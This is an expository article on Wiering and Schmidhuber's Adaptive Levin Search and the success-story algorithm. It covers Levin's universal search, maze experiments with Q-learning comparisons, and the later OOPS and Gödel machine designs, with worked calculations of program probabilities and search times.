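# Adaptive Levin Search: Wiering and Schmidhuber's program search that learns from past solutions

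## Levin's universal search and its trial on a large maze, 1973 to 1996

Adaptive Levin Search (ALS) solves a series of problems by searching through computer programs. Whenever it finds a program that works, it makes that program's instructions more probable in later searches. Wiering and Schmidhuber introduced the method in a conference paper, *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (1996), while working at IDSIA, a Swiss institute for artificial intelligence. The algorithms and figures below come from a longer journal paper, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering's *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997).

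ALS builds on a search method that Leonid Levin, a mathematician then living in the Soviet Union, published in 1973. The method is called universal search or Levin search, and it applies to problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. For example, finding a mathematical proof may take years, but checking it line by line is routine.

Levin search runs candidate programs and checks each one's output, instead of trying every possible answer directly. This helps when the answer is long and has a pattern. A route through a maze may take more than a hundred steps, and the number of possible routes of that length is astronomical. But if the route repeats the same few moves, a program of a few lines with a loop can produce it, and there are far fewer programs that short.

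The search uses each program's probability to choose what to try first. This is the chance of producing exactly that program by picking each instruction at random, and it equals the product of the probabilities of the program's instructions and of any parameters they take. With nine equally likely instructions that take no parameters, a one-line program has probability 1/9 and a two-line program 1/81. Theorists usually write programs as strings of bits, and a program of *l* bits then has probability 2^−*l*. Under both schemes, long programs are improbable, so the search tries them late.

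### Rationing the running time

Some programs never halt, and no general procedure can determine in advance which ones. A search that ran each program to its end before starting the next would get stuck at the first endless loop. Giving every program an equal share of time would not work either, because there are infinitely many programs.

Unequal shares do work, as in a simple scheme due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The scheme lists all programs and gives program 1 every second step of computing time, program 2 every second step of what remains, program 3 every second step of what remains after that, and so on. The order of execution therefore begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Every program gets some time, and an endless loop wastes only its own share. If program *k* solves the problem, the search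 takes roughly 2^*k* times as long as program *k* would have taken alone. Levin search also gives programs unequal shares, but bases them on each program's probability instead of its place in a list.

A real computer handles this in rounds. The procedure that Schmidhuber and colleagues used has a counter called Phase and a constant *c*:

1. Set Phase to 1.
2. Run every program whose probability is at least 1/Phase, and stop each one after (probability × Phase) / *c* steps. If a program solves the problem, return it and end the search.
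3. Double Phase and go back to step 2, up to some preset maximum.

In the maze experiment described below, *c* was 0.005. A one-line program of probability 1/9 first runs when Phase reaches 16, for up to 355 steps. When Phase reaches 128, the same program can run for up to 2,844 steps, and two-line programs of probability 1/81 run for the first time, for up to 316 steps each. A new program's allowance always starts between 200 and 400 steps and doubles every round after that.

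If a program of probability *D* solves the problem in *t* steps, where *t* is at least 1/*c*, the whole search takes fewer than 4*t*/*D* steps. The program succeeds in the first round in which *D* × Phase / *c* is at least *t*. Because Phase doubles each round, it is then smaller than 2*ct*/*D*. A round takes at most Phase/*c* steps if the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, as the theory requires. The last round therefore takes fewer than 2*t*/*D* steps. The earlier rounds together also take fewer than 2*t*/*D* steps, because their limits add up to less than the last round's limit.

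In this bound, *D* depends on the program and stays the same however large the problem grows. If some program solves problems of size *n* in a time proportional to *f*(*n*), Levin search does too, even if nobody knows which program that is. The search is optimal in the sense that no program for the task is faster by more than a constant factor. The running time *t* must include the time for checking the answer, so the method suits only problems whose answers can be checked quickly.

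Levin stated the result in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* as the second of two theorems, without proving it or describing the algorithm. The paper became famous for the first theorem, which contained Levin's independent discovery of what is now called NP-completeness. According to Lipton (2011) in *Levin's Great Discoveries*, the computer scientist Boris Trakhtenbrot believed that readers overlooked the search result in their excitement over the rest of the paper, and said that Vladimir Sazonov eventually proved it.

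Levin nearly left the optimal search out of his publication. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he recalled that Andrei Kolmogorov, the leading figure in the field in Moscow, found the notion of an optimal algorithm too abstract and wanted him to publish only the other half of the work. Levin then ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends urged him to publish everything while he still could. Kolmogorov agreed that he could include the optimal search.

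### The size of the constant

Kolmogorov had a point, because the constant factor can cancel the whole benefit. Schaul and Schmidhuber observe in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that for some problems the fastest program seems unlikely to fit into fewer than 50 bits of a general-purpose language. A 50-bit program has a probability of 2^−50, so the search may take about 10^15 times as long as the program itself. A program that runs in a thousandth of a second could therefore take more than 30,000 years to find.

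Levin notes that each wasted bit in a program's encoding doubles the search time, so the choice of programming language decides whether the search is feasible. He is not convinced that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet they can prove Fermat's theorem, which suggests to him that people have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He admits that this is only a feeling, and he considers it an open question whether a nearly perfect search algorithm exists.

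The practical solution is to pick a language in which the programs one hopes to find are short. Schaul and Schmidhuber write that a more general language brings a larger slowdown, and that the slowdown can be reduced only by biasing the language toward particular problems. A search over a restricted language still comes within a constant factor of the best program that language can express, but no longer of the best program overall.

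For two decades, Levin search attracted little attention outside theory, though Schmidhuber was an exception. His *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), which grew out of a 1995 conference paper, used a probabilistic search modelled on Levin's to find programs that compute the weights of small neural networks. On certain toy problems, the resulting networks generalized better than those produced by earlier neural-network algorithms. According to the abstract, large applications and learning from one problem to the next were not yet feasible.

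### Tasks in which different places look the same

The maze experiments of 1996 and 1997 concern partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), tasks in which the agent's current observation does not tell it which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a large office building, where one hallway intersection looks much like another. A robot that reacts only to its current observation will do the same thing at every intersection that looks the same. To do better, it needs some memory of its past actions and observations.

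This is a problem for Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state, and updates it after every move. When the agent can tell all states apart and keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge on the correct values. When it can't tell all states apart, the table has one row per observation, so two states that look alike share a row and get the same action.

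Confusing even a single pair of states can ruin an agent's performance. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, construct a task with two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward *R* and takes the agent to the other state, while B incurs a penalty of *R* and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that could tell the states apart would earn *R* on every move, but one that always takes the same action earns *R* at most once and then loses *R* on every later move. The loss grows with *R*, which can be made as large as one likes.

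Tossing a coin on each move raises the average to zero. Alternating between A and B does much better, with at most one loss at the start and a gain on every later move. But to alternate, the agent must remember its last action, and a table from observations to actions can't store that.

The three-line program "do A, do B, go back to line 1" solves the task, and the only memory it needs is the computer's record of which line comes next. Schmidhuber and colleagues expect a search over programs to cope with partially observable mazes for this reason. The agent can behave differently in two places that look the same because it reaches them at different lines of its program.

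### The 39 × 38 maze

Wiering and Schmidhuber's largest test of plain Levin search used a maze of 39 by 38 fields, 952 of them free, with one starting position and one goal. The shortest path between them took 127 steps. This was a big maze for the time. A well-known maze from Andrew McCallum's earlier work on partially observable tasks had 23 free fields.

The agent had nine instructions. Eight of them made it walk forward until one of three conditions held: a wall directly ahead, a free field on the left, or a free field on the right. Two of the eight stopped it at a wall and then turned it left or right. The other six stopped it at an opening on one side and then turned it left, turned it right or left its direction unchanged. The agent could perceive only what these three tests told it, and each test gave the same result at a great many places in the maze.

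The ninth instruction, Jump, sends execution to a given line of the program a given number of times before execution continues to the next line. The number ranges from 1 to 6, where 6 means an endless loop. Jump lets the agent follow a repetitive route with a short program instead of one that lists every move.

The agent started from the same position for every program. Walking into a wall ended the attempt, which made the task considerably harder, and reaching the goal at any moment counted as success. Levin search requires problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Hutter lists reinforcement learning in general among the problems that do not meet this requirement, but the maze meets it because the simulation shows whether the agent has reached the goal while the program runs.

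The search found this program:

1. Walk forward until the field on the left is free.
2. Jump to line 1, three times.
3. Walk forward until the field on the left is free, then turn left.
4. Jump to line 1, five times.

Lines 1 and 2 take the agent past four openings on its left. Line 3 takes it to the fifth, where it turns. Line 4 repeats these steps until the agent has done them six times. Turning left at every fifth opening is therefore enough to solve a maze that looks complicated on paper.

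The probability of the program follows from the equal starting probabilities. Each of the four instructions has probability 1/9. Each Jump also needs a target line, with probability 1/4 because the program has four lines, and a number of repetitions, with probability 1/6. The product is

(1/9)^4 × (1/4)^2 × (1/6)^2 = 1 / 3,779,136,

or about 2.65 × 10^−7. The program therefore has to wait until Phase exceeds 3,779,136. Since Phase runs through the powers of two, this first happens at 2^22, or 4,194,304. The allowance in that round is 4,194,304 / 3,779,136 / 0.005, about 222 steps. The path needs 127, and the half-dozen turns and roughly thirty executed jumps fit into the remainder, so the program succeeds on its first trial.

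Schmidhuber and colleagues included forward steps and turns in their reported totals but not jumps, reasoning that a real robot would spend far more time moving than jumping between lines of code. They compared Levin search with random search and three versions of Q-learning. They had first roughly tuned the Q-learning settings on smaller mazes that Q-learning could solve.

| Method | Information available to it | Steps needed |
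|---|---|---|
| Levin search | The three tests inside the instructions | 97,395,311 |
| Q-learning, full state | Which of the 952 fields the agent is on | 694,933 (average of 10 runs) |
| Q-learning, surroundings | Which of the four neighbouring fields have walls | No solution within 10^9 (5 runs) |
| Q-learning, recent history | The last five instructions executed | No solution within 10^9 (5 runs) |
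| Random search | The three tests inside the instructions | No solution within 10^9 (5 runs) |

The full-state learner was about 140 times faster than Levin search, but it was solving an easier problem. The experimenters included it to measure how much difficulty partial observability adds. The other methods faced partial observability too, and Levin search found a shortest path in less than a tenth of the steps that they used without finding any path.

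The surroundings learner fails for the reason that Singh and colleagues identified. It cannot count, so it cannot pass four openings and turn at the fifth if they all look alike. The history learner's table could hold the winning behaviour, because its last five instructions show when it has just passed four openings. But the reward comes only at the goal, and to get there by this route the learner must make up to thirty correct choices in a row from eight instructions. The chance of finding that exact sequence at random is around one in 10^27, compared with one in 3.8 million for a program that produces the same behaviour with two loops. Memory matters, but most of the advantage probably comes from the Jump instruction, which neither random search nor any of the Q-learners had.

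The experiment therefore also provides little evidence about Levin's way of allocating running time. Random search had to run without the Jump instruction because, with no limit on running time, it could have entered an endless loop. A fairer comparison would have been a random search that drew programs from the same nine instructions and stopped each one after a few hundred steps. If it drew only four-line programs, it would have needed about 3.8 million draws on average to find this particular solution. Levin search has the advantage that it does not need the right program length or cut-off to be set beforehand, but nobody measured how large that advantage is.

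Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they ran a restricted version of Levin search. Its nine instructions can express a solution to any maze that does not require the agent to turn round in a corridor, but nothing outside mazes. "Walk forward until the field on the left is free" is a single instruction, with a probability of 1/9, because someone who knew the task was a maze designed it that way. The solution takes about 22 bits in this language. If it had needed 50 in a general-purpose language, the search would have taken about 300 million times as long. The optimality theorem does not rule out such a slowdown, because it describes what happens as problems grow, and for a single maze the constant factor accounts for practically all of the search time.

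The maze was favourable to Levin search too. Wiering and Schmidhuber describe its shortest path as having low complexity, and the other mazes on which they report similar results also had short programs as solutions. They acknowledge that almost all possible problems have no short solution and that neither Levin search nor any other method can solve those quickly. But they argue that the world is regular and that problems with short solutions are common in it. This seems reasonable, although nobody can judge how common such problems are from a handful of mazes with regular solutions.

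The instruction probabilities did not change during the experiment. If Levin search had been given a second maze whose solution differed from the first in one line, it would have started again with every instruction at 1/9 and needed about as much computation. This waste led Wiering and Schmidhuber to make the probabilities adaptive.

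## Adaptive Levin Search and the undoing of harmful updates, 1996 to 1997

Ray Solomonoff, who developed the theory of algorithmic probability, had proposed a way to avoid this waste a decade earlier. His *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986) describes a machine that works through a series of problems with a search much like Levin's. After each solution, the machine revises the probabilities that guide the search. Solomonoff called this revision compression because the machine looks for a shorter description of everything it has solved so far. It gives short codes to sequences of operations that keep recurring. Short codes amount to high probabilities, so the next search tries those sequences earlier.

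One of his examples is a machine learning arithmetic notation from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". The machine has seven symbols, three for the items before the colon and four for arithmetic operations. The program "first item, second item, add" starts with a probability of (1/7)^3, or 1/343. After many examples, the first symbol of the solution is nearly always "first item" and the second nearly always "second item", so the probabilities of those two symbols approach 1. The last symbol is addition if the problem has a plus sign and multiplication if it has a times sign. Probabilities that take the sign into account can make this symbol nearly certain too.

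Solomonoff conceded that he had programmed very little of the system. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* includes a 1989 paper about training such a machine on problems of increasing difficulty, and a 2002 report in which he explains that the updates in effect make harder problems small enough for Levin search. In *Gigamachine*, Özkural (2017) designed a system of this kind for desktop computers. The update in ALS is far simpler than Solomonoff's compression, but Wiering and Schmidhuber ran it on actual tasks.

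### The update rule

ALS keeps a table with a separate row of probabilities for each line of a program. In the maze language with its nine instructions, every entry starts at 1/9. ALS runs Levin search on the first problem, and if the search finds a solution, it goes through the successful program line by line. For the instruction that the program used on that line, it changes the probability *P* to

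*P* + γ(1 − *P*),

and for each of the other eight instructions it changes *P* to

(1 − γ)*P*.

The nine probabilities still add up to 1. The learning rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. The two parameters of the Jump instruction have their own tables, which follow the same rule. The next search starts with the new probabilities. If a search fails, all probabilities stay as they are.

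Schmidhuber and colleagues relate the rule to linear reward-inaction, a method from the 1970s that makes an action more likely after a reward and changes nothing after a failure. ALS differs in that it searches through whole programs rather than choosing among single actions.

Suppose that γ is 0.32 and the first search finds a program of four instructions. On each line, the probability of the instruction used rises from 0.111 to 0.396, and that of every other instruction falls to 0.076. Leaving Jump parameters aside, the update has the following effect on four-line programs:

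| Lines with the same instruction as the solution | Probability after the update, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 4 | 160 times as high |
| 3 | 31 times as high |
| 2 | 6 times as high |
| 1 | About the same |
| 0 | 5 times lower |

Search time is roughly inversely proportional to the program's probability. If the next problem needs a program that differs from the first program in one line, ALS should find it about 31 times faster than plain Levin search. If the two programs have nothing in common, ALS should take about five times longer than plain Levin search.

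Repetition makes the possible loss much larger. After ten successes in a row with the same program, each of its instructions has a probability of 0.98, and every alternative has a probability of about 1 in 430. A program that shares two of the four lines is 29 times less probable than at the start, and one that shares none is five million times less probable. ALS has then overfitted to one solution and can hardly find a different one.

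The table also does not capture similarities that a programmer would notice at once. It records which instruction worked on which line, so ALS usually loses the benefit when a new first instruction moves the whole solution down one line. The probabilities in ALS do not depend on the problem, unlike those in Solomonoff's arithmetic example, so ALS applies whatever it learns from one task to every later task.

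Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the updates are not proven to speed up later searches, and they doubt that any method could guarantee this in general. In almost all sequences of problems, the solutions have no information in common, so learning can carry over only between related tasks. They therefore added a second algorithm to undo updates that had not helped.

### The success-story algorithm

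This second algorithm is called environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA) in the 1996 paper and the success-story algorithm (SSA) in the 1997 paper. It keeps a change to the probabilities, or bias shift, only as long as the agent has collected reward faster since the change than before it. Time is measured continuously from the start of the first task and includes time spent on failed programs, so a change that slows the search counts as harmful even if the search eventually succeeds.

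SSA uses a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first to come off. The stack holds copies of old probabilities, along with tags that record the time and the total reward up to that time. After each search, SSA does the following:

1. If the stack has no tags, add one with the current time and total reward, and stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the average reward per step since the latest tag. Calculate it also since the tag before that, or since the start if there is only one tag.
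3. If the first average is higher, add a new tag and stop.
4. If it is not, restore the probabilities saved since the latest tag, remove that tag and go back to step 1.

If the search succeeded, ALS then pushes copies of the rows it is about to change onto the stack and makes its update.

For example, suppose the stack has a tag at time 1,000, when the total reward was 1, and another at time 2,000, when it was 3. An update followed each tag. At time 4,000, the total reward is 5. Since time 2,000 the agent has earned 2 in 2,000 steps, or 1 per thousand. Since time 1,000 it has earned 4 in 3,000 steps, or 1.33 per thousand. The later update fails the test, so SSA restores the probabilities from just before that update and removes its tag.

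SSA then tests the earlier update. The rate since time 1,000 is 1.33 per thousand, which is higher than the rate since the start, 1.25 per thousand (5 in 4,000 steps). SSA therefore keeps the earlier update and adds a new tag for time 4,000.

If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to the current time *t*, and the surviving tags date from times *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, every call of SSA ensures that

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < … < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*ₖ))/(*t* − *t*ₖ).

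The surviving tags divide the agent's life into periods, and the agent earned reward faster in each period than in the one before. In the example, the rates were 1, 2 and 1 per thousand steps, and the later update was undone because the rate fell in the last period.

This guarantee holds even when the agent cannot tell its states apart, but it concerns only the past. SSA relies on the assumption that updates that have survived so far will remain useful until the next test. An agent that never changes its probabilities also satisfies the condition. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that SSA may not find the best behaviour and that nobody can say in general how fast it will improve.

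Each update gets credit for all the reward that comes after it, including reward that later updates helped to earn. Schmidhuber and colleagues intended this, because early learning may be useful mainly for making later learning faster. But a useless update can then survive because good ones followed it. SSA can also undo a useful update, because a harder task lowers the reward rate just as a bad update does, and SSA has only one history from which to tell them apart.

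### Seven goals in one maze

To test ALS and SSA, Schmidhuber and colleagues used a maze of 23 by 23 fields with one starting position and seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The instructions were those of the larger maze, except that Jump could now repeat up to 14 times or endlessly. The agent first had to find goals 1 to 4, one after another, ten times over. It then did the same with goals 1 to 5, 1 to 6 and 1 to 7, for a total of 40 epochs. ALS updated the probabilities each time the agent reached a goal. The reward was 1 divided by the length of the path, so distant goals earned less.

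In one version of the experiment, the probabilities returned to their equal starting values at the start of each set, while in the other they carried over. The table shows how many thousands of steps the agent needed on its first pass through each set.

| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| ALS, with resets | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
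| ALS with SSA, with resets | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| ALS, no resets | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| ALS with SSA, no resets | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

ALS did not help with the first four goals, which many easily found programs can reach, but it helped greatly on the full set. Plain Levin search needed 17,295 thousand steps for goal 7 alone. Starting from equal probabilities, ALS found all seven goals in 650 thousand steps, or 405 thousand with SSA. Searching for goal 7 directly therefore took about 27 times as many steps as solving the six easier goals first and then the seventh with ALS, and about 43 times as many as with ALS and SSA. This is probably the most convincing comparison in the experiment, because it counts all earlier training.

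The figures without resets are lower still, but by then the agent had practised goals 1 to 6 for many epochs. Plain Levin search could have stored its solutions to those goals and searched only for the seventh. The fairer comparison is therefore with 17.295 million steps, which is 60 times as many as ALS needed and 75 times as many as ALS with SSA needed.

Carrying the probabilities over from one set to the next did not always help. When goal 5 first appeared, both versions of ALS needed more steps without resets than with them. Schmidhuber and colleagues explain that ten epochs of practice on goals 1 to 4 had specialized the probabilities too much. Over all 40 epochs, carrying the probabilities over saved steps only with SSA, which could undo part of the learning. ALS alone needed 1.82 million steps without resets and 1.67 million with them, while ALS with SSA needed 873,000 without resets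 and 1.05 million with them.

SSA reduced the number of steps in every column of the table. With resets, ALS alone needed between 6% and 67% more steps than ALS with SSA, and without resets between 13% and 126% more. The largest difference came when goal 6 first appeared. The simplest program for goal 5 was:

1. Walk forward until blocked, then turn left.
2. Jump to line 1, eleven times.
3. Walk forward until blocked, then turn right.
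4. Walk forward until blocked, then turn right.

The best program for goal 6 has the same first three lines, but its fourth is "Jump to line 3, three times". After practice on goal 5, the table gave a walking instruction a high probability on line 4 and Jump a low one. Goal 5 could also have been solved with "Jump to line 3, once" on line 4, which has the same effect as writing line 3 twice. That solution would have been better preparation, because only the number of repetitions would have had to change for goal 6. But with equal starting probabilities, the walking instruction on line 4 is 60 times as probable as that jump with its two parameters, so Levin search tries the walking instruction first.

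SSA corrected this without any information about the programs. While the search for goal 6 used up time without earning enough reward, SSA undid recent updates, and Jump became more probable again. With SSA, the agent went through goals 1 to 6 in 85 thousand steps, compared with 192 thousand for ALS alone.

By the end of the 40 epochs, ALS alone had accumulated 377 changes with resets and 996 without, counting each changed row of probabilities separately. With SSA, only 61 and 63 remained. Performance was better with SSA, which suggests that most of the changes ALS alone had stored were unnecessary or harmful.

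SSA also made the choice of learning rate less critical. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried every value from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, and ALS with SSA solved all the tasks within 100 million steps at every one. Without SSA or resets, ALS solved them all only with small learning rates, and large ones left many goals unsolved. It did best at 0.05, where a success makes a four-line program only about four times as probable. This small increase is probably why it was slow to benefit from practice. It spent 840 thousand steps on the 36 epochs in which every goal was already familiar, while ALS with resets and a learning rate of 0.32 spent 70 thousand.

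In the final epoch, ALS with SSA needed 2,673 steps for the seven goals with resets and 4,728 without them. Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute the difference to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions. Probabilities shaped by old tasks can lead the search quickly to an acceptable program for a new task without making the best program more likely.

These results come from a single maze and a favourable series of tasks. All seven goals had the same starting position, and at least some of their solutions shared most of their lines. The published figures also use the learning rates that worked best on this series, and finding those rates took a lot of computation. Even if every run of ALS with SSA had been as fast as the best one without resets, 95 runs would have taken more than 80 million steps, about twice what plain Levin search needed to go through each of the four sets once. Someone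 with a new series of tasks would not know the best learning rate in advance, so SSA's robustness matters more in practice than its best result.

### A small reimplementation from 2026

A recent program, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, tests SSA without ALS. It is one of 58 small reimplementations in *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026), a catalogue on GitHub, and appears under the project's name without an individual author. Its maze has 5 by 5 fields, 21 of them free. The agent starts in the centre and must learn the way to each of the four corners in turn, with 200 attempts per corner. It senses the walls around it and has one bit of memory. Instead of program search, it uses REINFORCE, a standard gradient method that adjusts a table of action preferences after every five attempts.

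The strict SSA test was too severe for this short experiment. The reward rate fell whenever the goal moved to a new corner, which made SSA undo nearly everything the agent had learned. cybertronai therefore exempted each update from testing for its first 200 steps. The searches in the 1997 experiment were much longer but had the same problem, because SSA cannot distinguish a new task from a bad update.

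The catalogue lists the experiment as a successful reproduction. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the agent reached the goal in 83% of its late attempts with SSA and in 70% without it. SSA helped on the second and fourth corners, but on the third the agent did slightly worse with it, at 43% compared with 50% without it. An agent that started from scratch at every corner reached the goal every time.

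SSA therefore limited the damage from earlier learning, but forgetting everything worked better still. This is consistent with the 1997 results. In such a small maze, each corner is easy to learn from scratch, and the habit of heading for one corner makes the next harder to find. In the larger maze, learning goal 7 from scratch took more than 17 million steps, so even an imperfect head start helped.

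## Schmidhuber's later self-improving systems, 1997 to 2011

ALS learns which instructions to try first, but its learning rule never changes. In the same 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested a second method, incremental self-improvement, which replaces the fixed rule with instructions in the program itself that change the probabilities. The system has to learn when and where to use these instructions.

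The program has 50 cells, and each cell has its own probabilities for the numbers 0 to 6. A pointer moves through the cells. At each stop the system draws a number, which stands for an instruction, and then draws that instruction's arguments from the cells that follow. Four of the seven instructions add, subtract, multiply or copy numbers, and a fifth sends the pointer back to the first cell. Of the other two, IncProb raises the probability of one number in one cell by 15%, and EndSelfMod ends a series of such changes. All numbers are equally probable at first, so the system begins by changing itself at random. SSA undoes any changes that do not lead to reward coming in faster.

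The main test was a series of five functions: *x* + *y*, then *x* + *y* − *z*, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of *x* + *y* − *z*. In each trial the system received random values and earned a reward of 1 for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct one. As its rewards came faster, the next function gradually replaced the current one. After about 10^8 trials, the system computed the fifth function almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10^17 trials. The solution fills 21 cells, each with seven possible numbers, so there are 7^21, or about 5.6 × 10^17, combinations.

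This comparison overstates the benefit of self-modification. Random search would have to find the last function from scratch, while the system first worked through four easier ones, and each function needs only one more instruction than the one before. An instruction with three arguments can take 7^4 = 2,401 forms, so a search that kept each solution and tried every possible next instruction would solve all five functions in about 12,000 trials at most. That search would need to be given two facts that the 1997 system was not: when the task changes, and that old solutions remain useful. But the experiment did not test a learner with a fixed update rule on the same series of functions, so it does not show how much the system gained by changing its own rule.

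The system made about 500,000 changes to its probabilities, of which about 200 survived. It used IncProb more often soon after the start and less often near the end, when little remained to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues found it hard to tell how far the system had really learned to learn.

In another experiment, two agents shared a simulated world of 600 by 500 pixels. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to fetch a second key and open the way to the goal. At first they reached the goal about once in 300,000 steps. After 130,000 trials they were about 60 times faster, averaged over four runs. Several versions of Q-learning failed at this task.

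### The case against ALS

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) criticized ALS for changing its probabilities in a rather arbitrary way, which could overfit to earlier tasks and make the search lose its bias-optimality. He also objected that the update rule was fixed, so it could not improve with experience. Incremental self-improvement had addressed the fixed rule, but it gave no guarantee about how it used its time.

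Levin's theorem describes what happens as problems grow. Bias-optimality concerns a limited amount of time on a single problem. Let *P*(*p* | *r*) be the probability of program *p* for problem *r*, and *t*(*p*, *r*) the time needed to create, run and check *p*. A search is *n*-bias-optimal if, for every total search time *T*, it solves every problem *r* that has a solution *p* with

*t*(*p*, *r*) ≤ *P*(*p* | *r*) × *T* / *n*.

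An *n*-bias-optimal search is bias-optimal if *n* = 1. Suppose a program has a probability of 1/1,000 and solves the problem in 50 steps. A bias-optimal search then succeeds within 50,000 steps, and an 8-bias-optimal search within 400,000.

Each search in ALS comes close to this standard relative to the probabilities it starts with. It may not do so relative to the original probabilities, because repeated successes with one program can make very different programs millions of times less probable.

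### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber's replacement, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), stores every successful program and never alters it. For each new task, it divides its time equally between two searches. One tries programs that extend the latest successful program. The other tries fresh programs, which may call stored programs or edit copies of them.

To find a single program that solves all tasks so far, OOPS must test a fresh program on every task, but an extension of the latest program only on the new one. This is because OOPS builds each program while running it, and adds an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code. On the old tasks, the stored program finishes before that point, so later additions cannot change its results.

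In OOPS, the opening of a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it. This lets OOPS search for better ways of searching, whereas ALS has one built-in rule for changing probabilities. The change applies only while OOPS tests programs with that opening, so a bad change wastes no more than that opening's share of the time. In ALS, a bad update slows every later search until SSA undoes it.

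Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal, allowing a factor of 2 each for dividing the time between two searches, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and restoring the computer's memory after each test. The doubling can slow the search by a factor of 4, as in the bound for plain Levin search, which would make the total 16, still a small factor. Storing a new program does not lower the probability of any program that already worked, so the guarantee still holds for later tasks.

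In the 2002 preprint of *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber called the method "the fastest general way of solving one task after another". The journal version more cautiously calls it time-optimal "in a certain sense". The guarantee limits the harm that old solutions can do but does not ensure that they will help. Schmidhuber notes that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than the final task alone, and that OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself. As stored programs accumulate, picking out the useful parts also becomes harder. OOPS must also be able to reset the environment after each test, which may be impossible with a physical robot.

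### Thirty disks in four days

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program can generate it by moving the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the other *n* − 1 on top of it.

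Without preparation, OOPS could not get beyond 3 disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore started it on 30 easier tasks, which were to write *k* ones followed by *k* twos, for *k* from 1 to 30. OOPS solved the first five with clumsy code that did not generalize. After about 0.3 days, it found a short recursive program that solved the sixth task and the remaining 24.

OOPS then moved on to the puzzle. It took more than a day to find a program for two disks. About three days into the run, it found one for three disks that was also general and solved every case up to 30 disks. The whole run of 60 tasks took about four days.

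The solver consists of ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of all instructions in the stored program for ones and twos, and the last seven solve the puzzle. The stored program was recursive, so the instructions for defining and calling procedures became more probable in the rest of the solver. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, cutting it from several years to a few days.

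Schmidhuber openly describes the help he gave the system. He supplied instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of two pegs, and he gave the program the number of disks and a number for each peg. He also made six instructions 74 times as probable as an ordinary one. Three of the six produce the numbers that stand for the puzzle's own instructions, and another raises the probabilities of a stored program's contents. He adjusted these boosts by hand between the two sets of tasks.

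The table, calculated from Schmidhuber's figures, shows how the boosts affect the probability of the seven-instruction solver alone and of the full program with its three-instruction opening.

| Starting probabilities | Seven instructions alone | With the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Six instructions boosted by hand | 4.5 × 10^−14 | 9.3 × 10^−11 |
| All 73 instructions equal | 9 × 10^−14 | 2.5 × 10^−17 |

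The last figure is (1/73)^3 × (74/438)^4 × (1/438)^3. The first factor is the probability of the opening, the second is that of the four instructions the opening makes more probable, and the third is that of the three it does not. With the boosts, the opening makes the solver about 2,000 times more probable. Without them, it makes the solver about 3,600 times less probable, because the three instructions it adds lower the probability more than they raise it. The reuse that Schmidhuber reports helped only because he had first made this kind of reuse easy to find.

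He also calculates that the solver's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^−6 if the language had contained only the instructions the solver needs. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any training, so a good choice of language would have helped far more than the 30 easier tasks did.

### The Gödel machine: proof before change

SSA measures the effect of a change only after making it, so it can keep a useless change or undo a good one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

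The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that

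utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search.

Once it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for every rewrite the machine might find later, so the inequality would be false if waiting for a better one were worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

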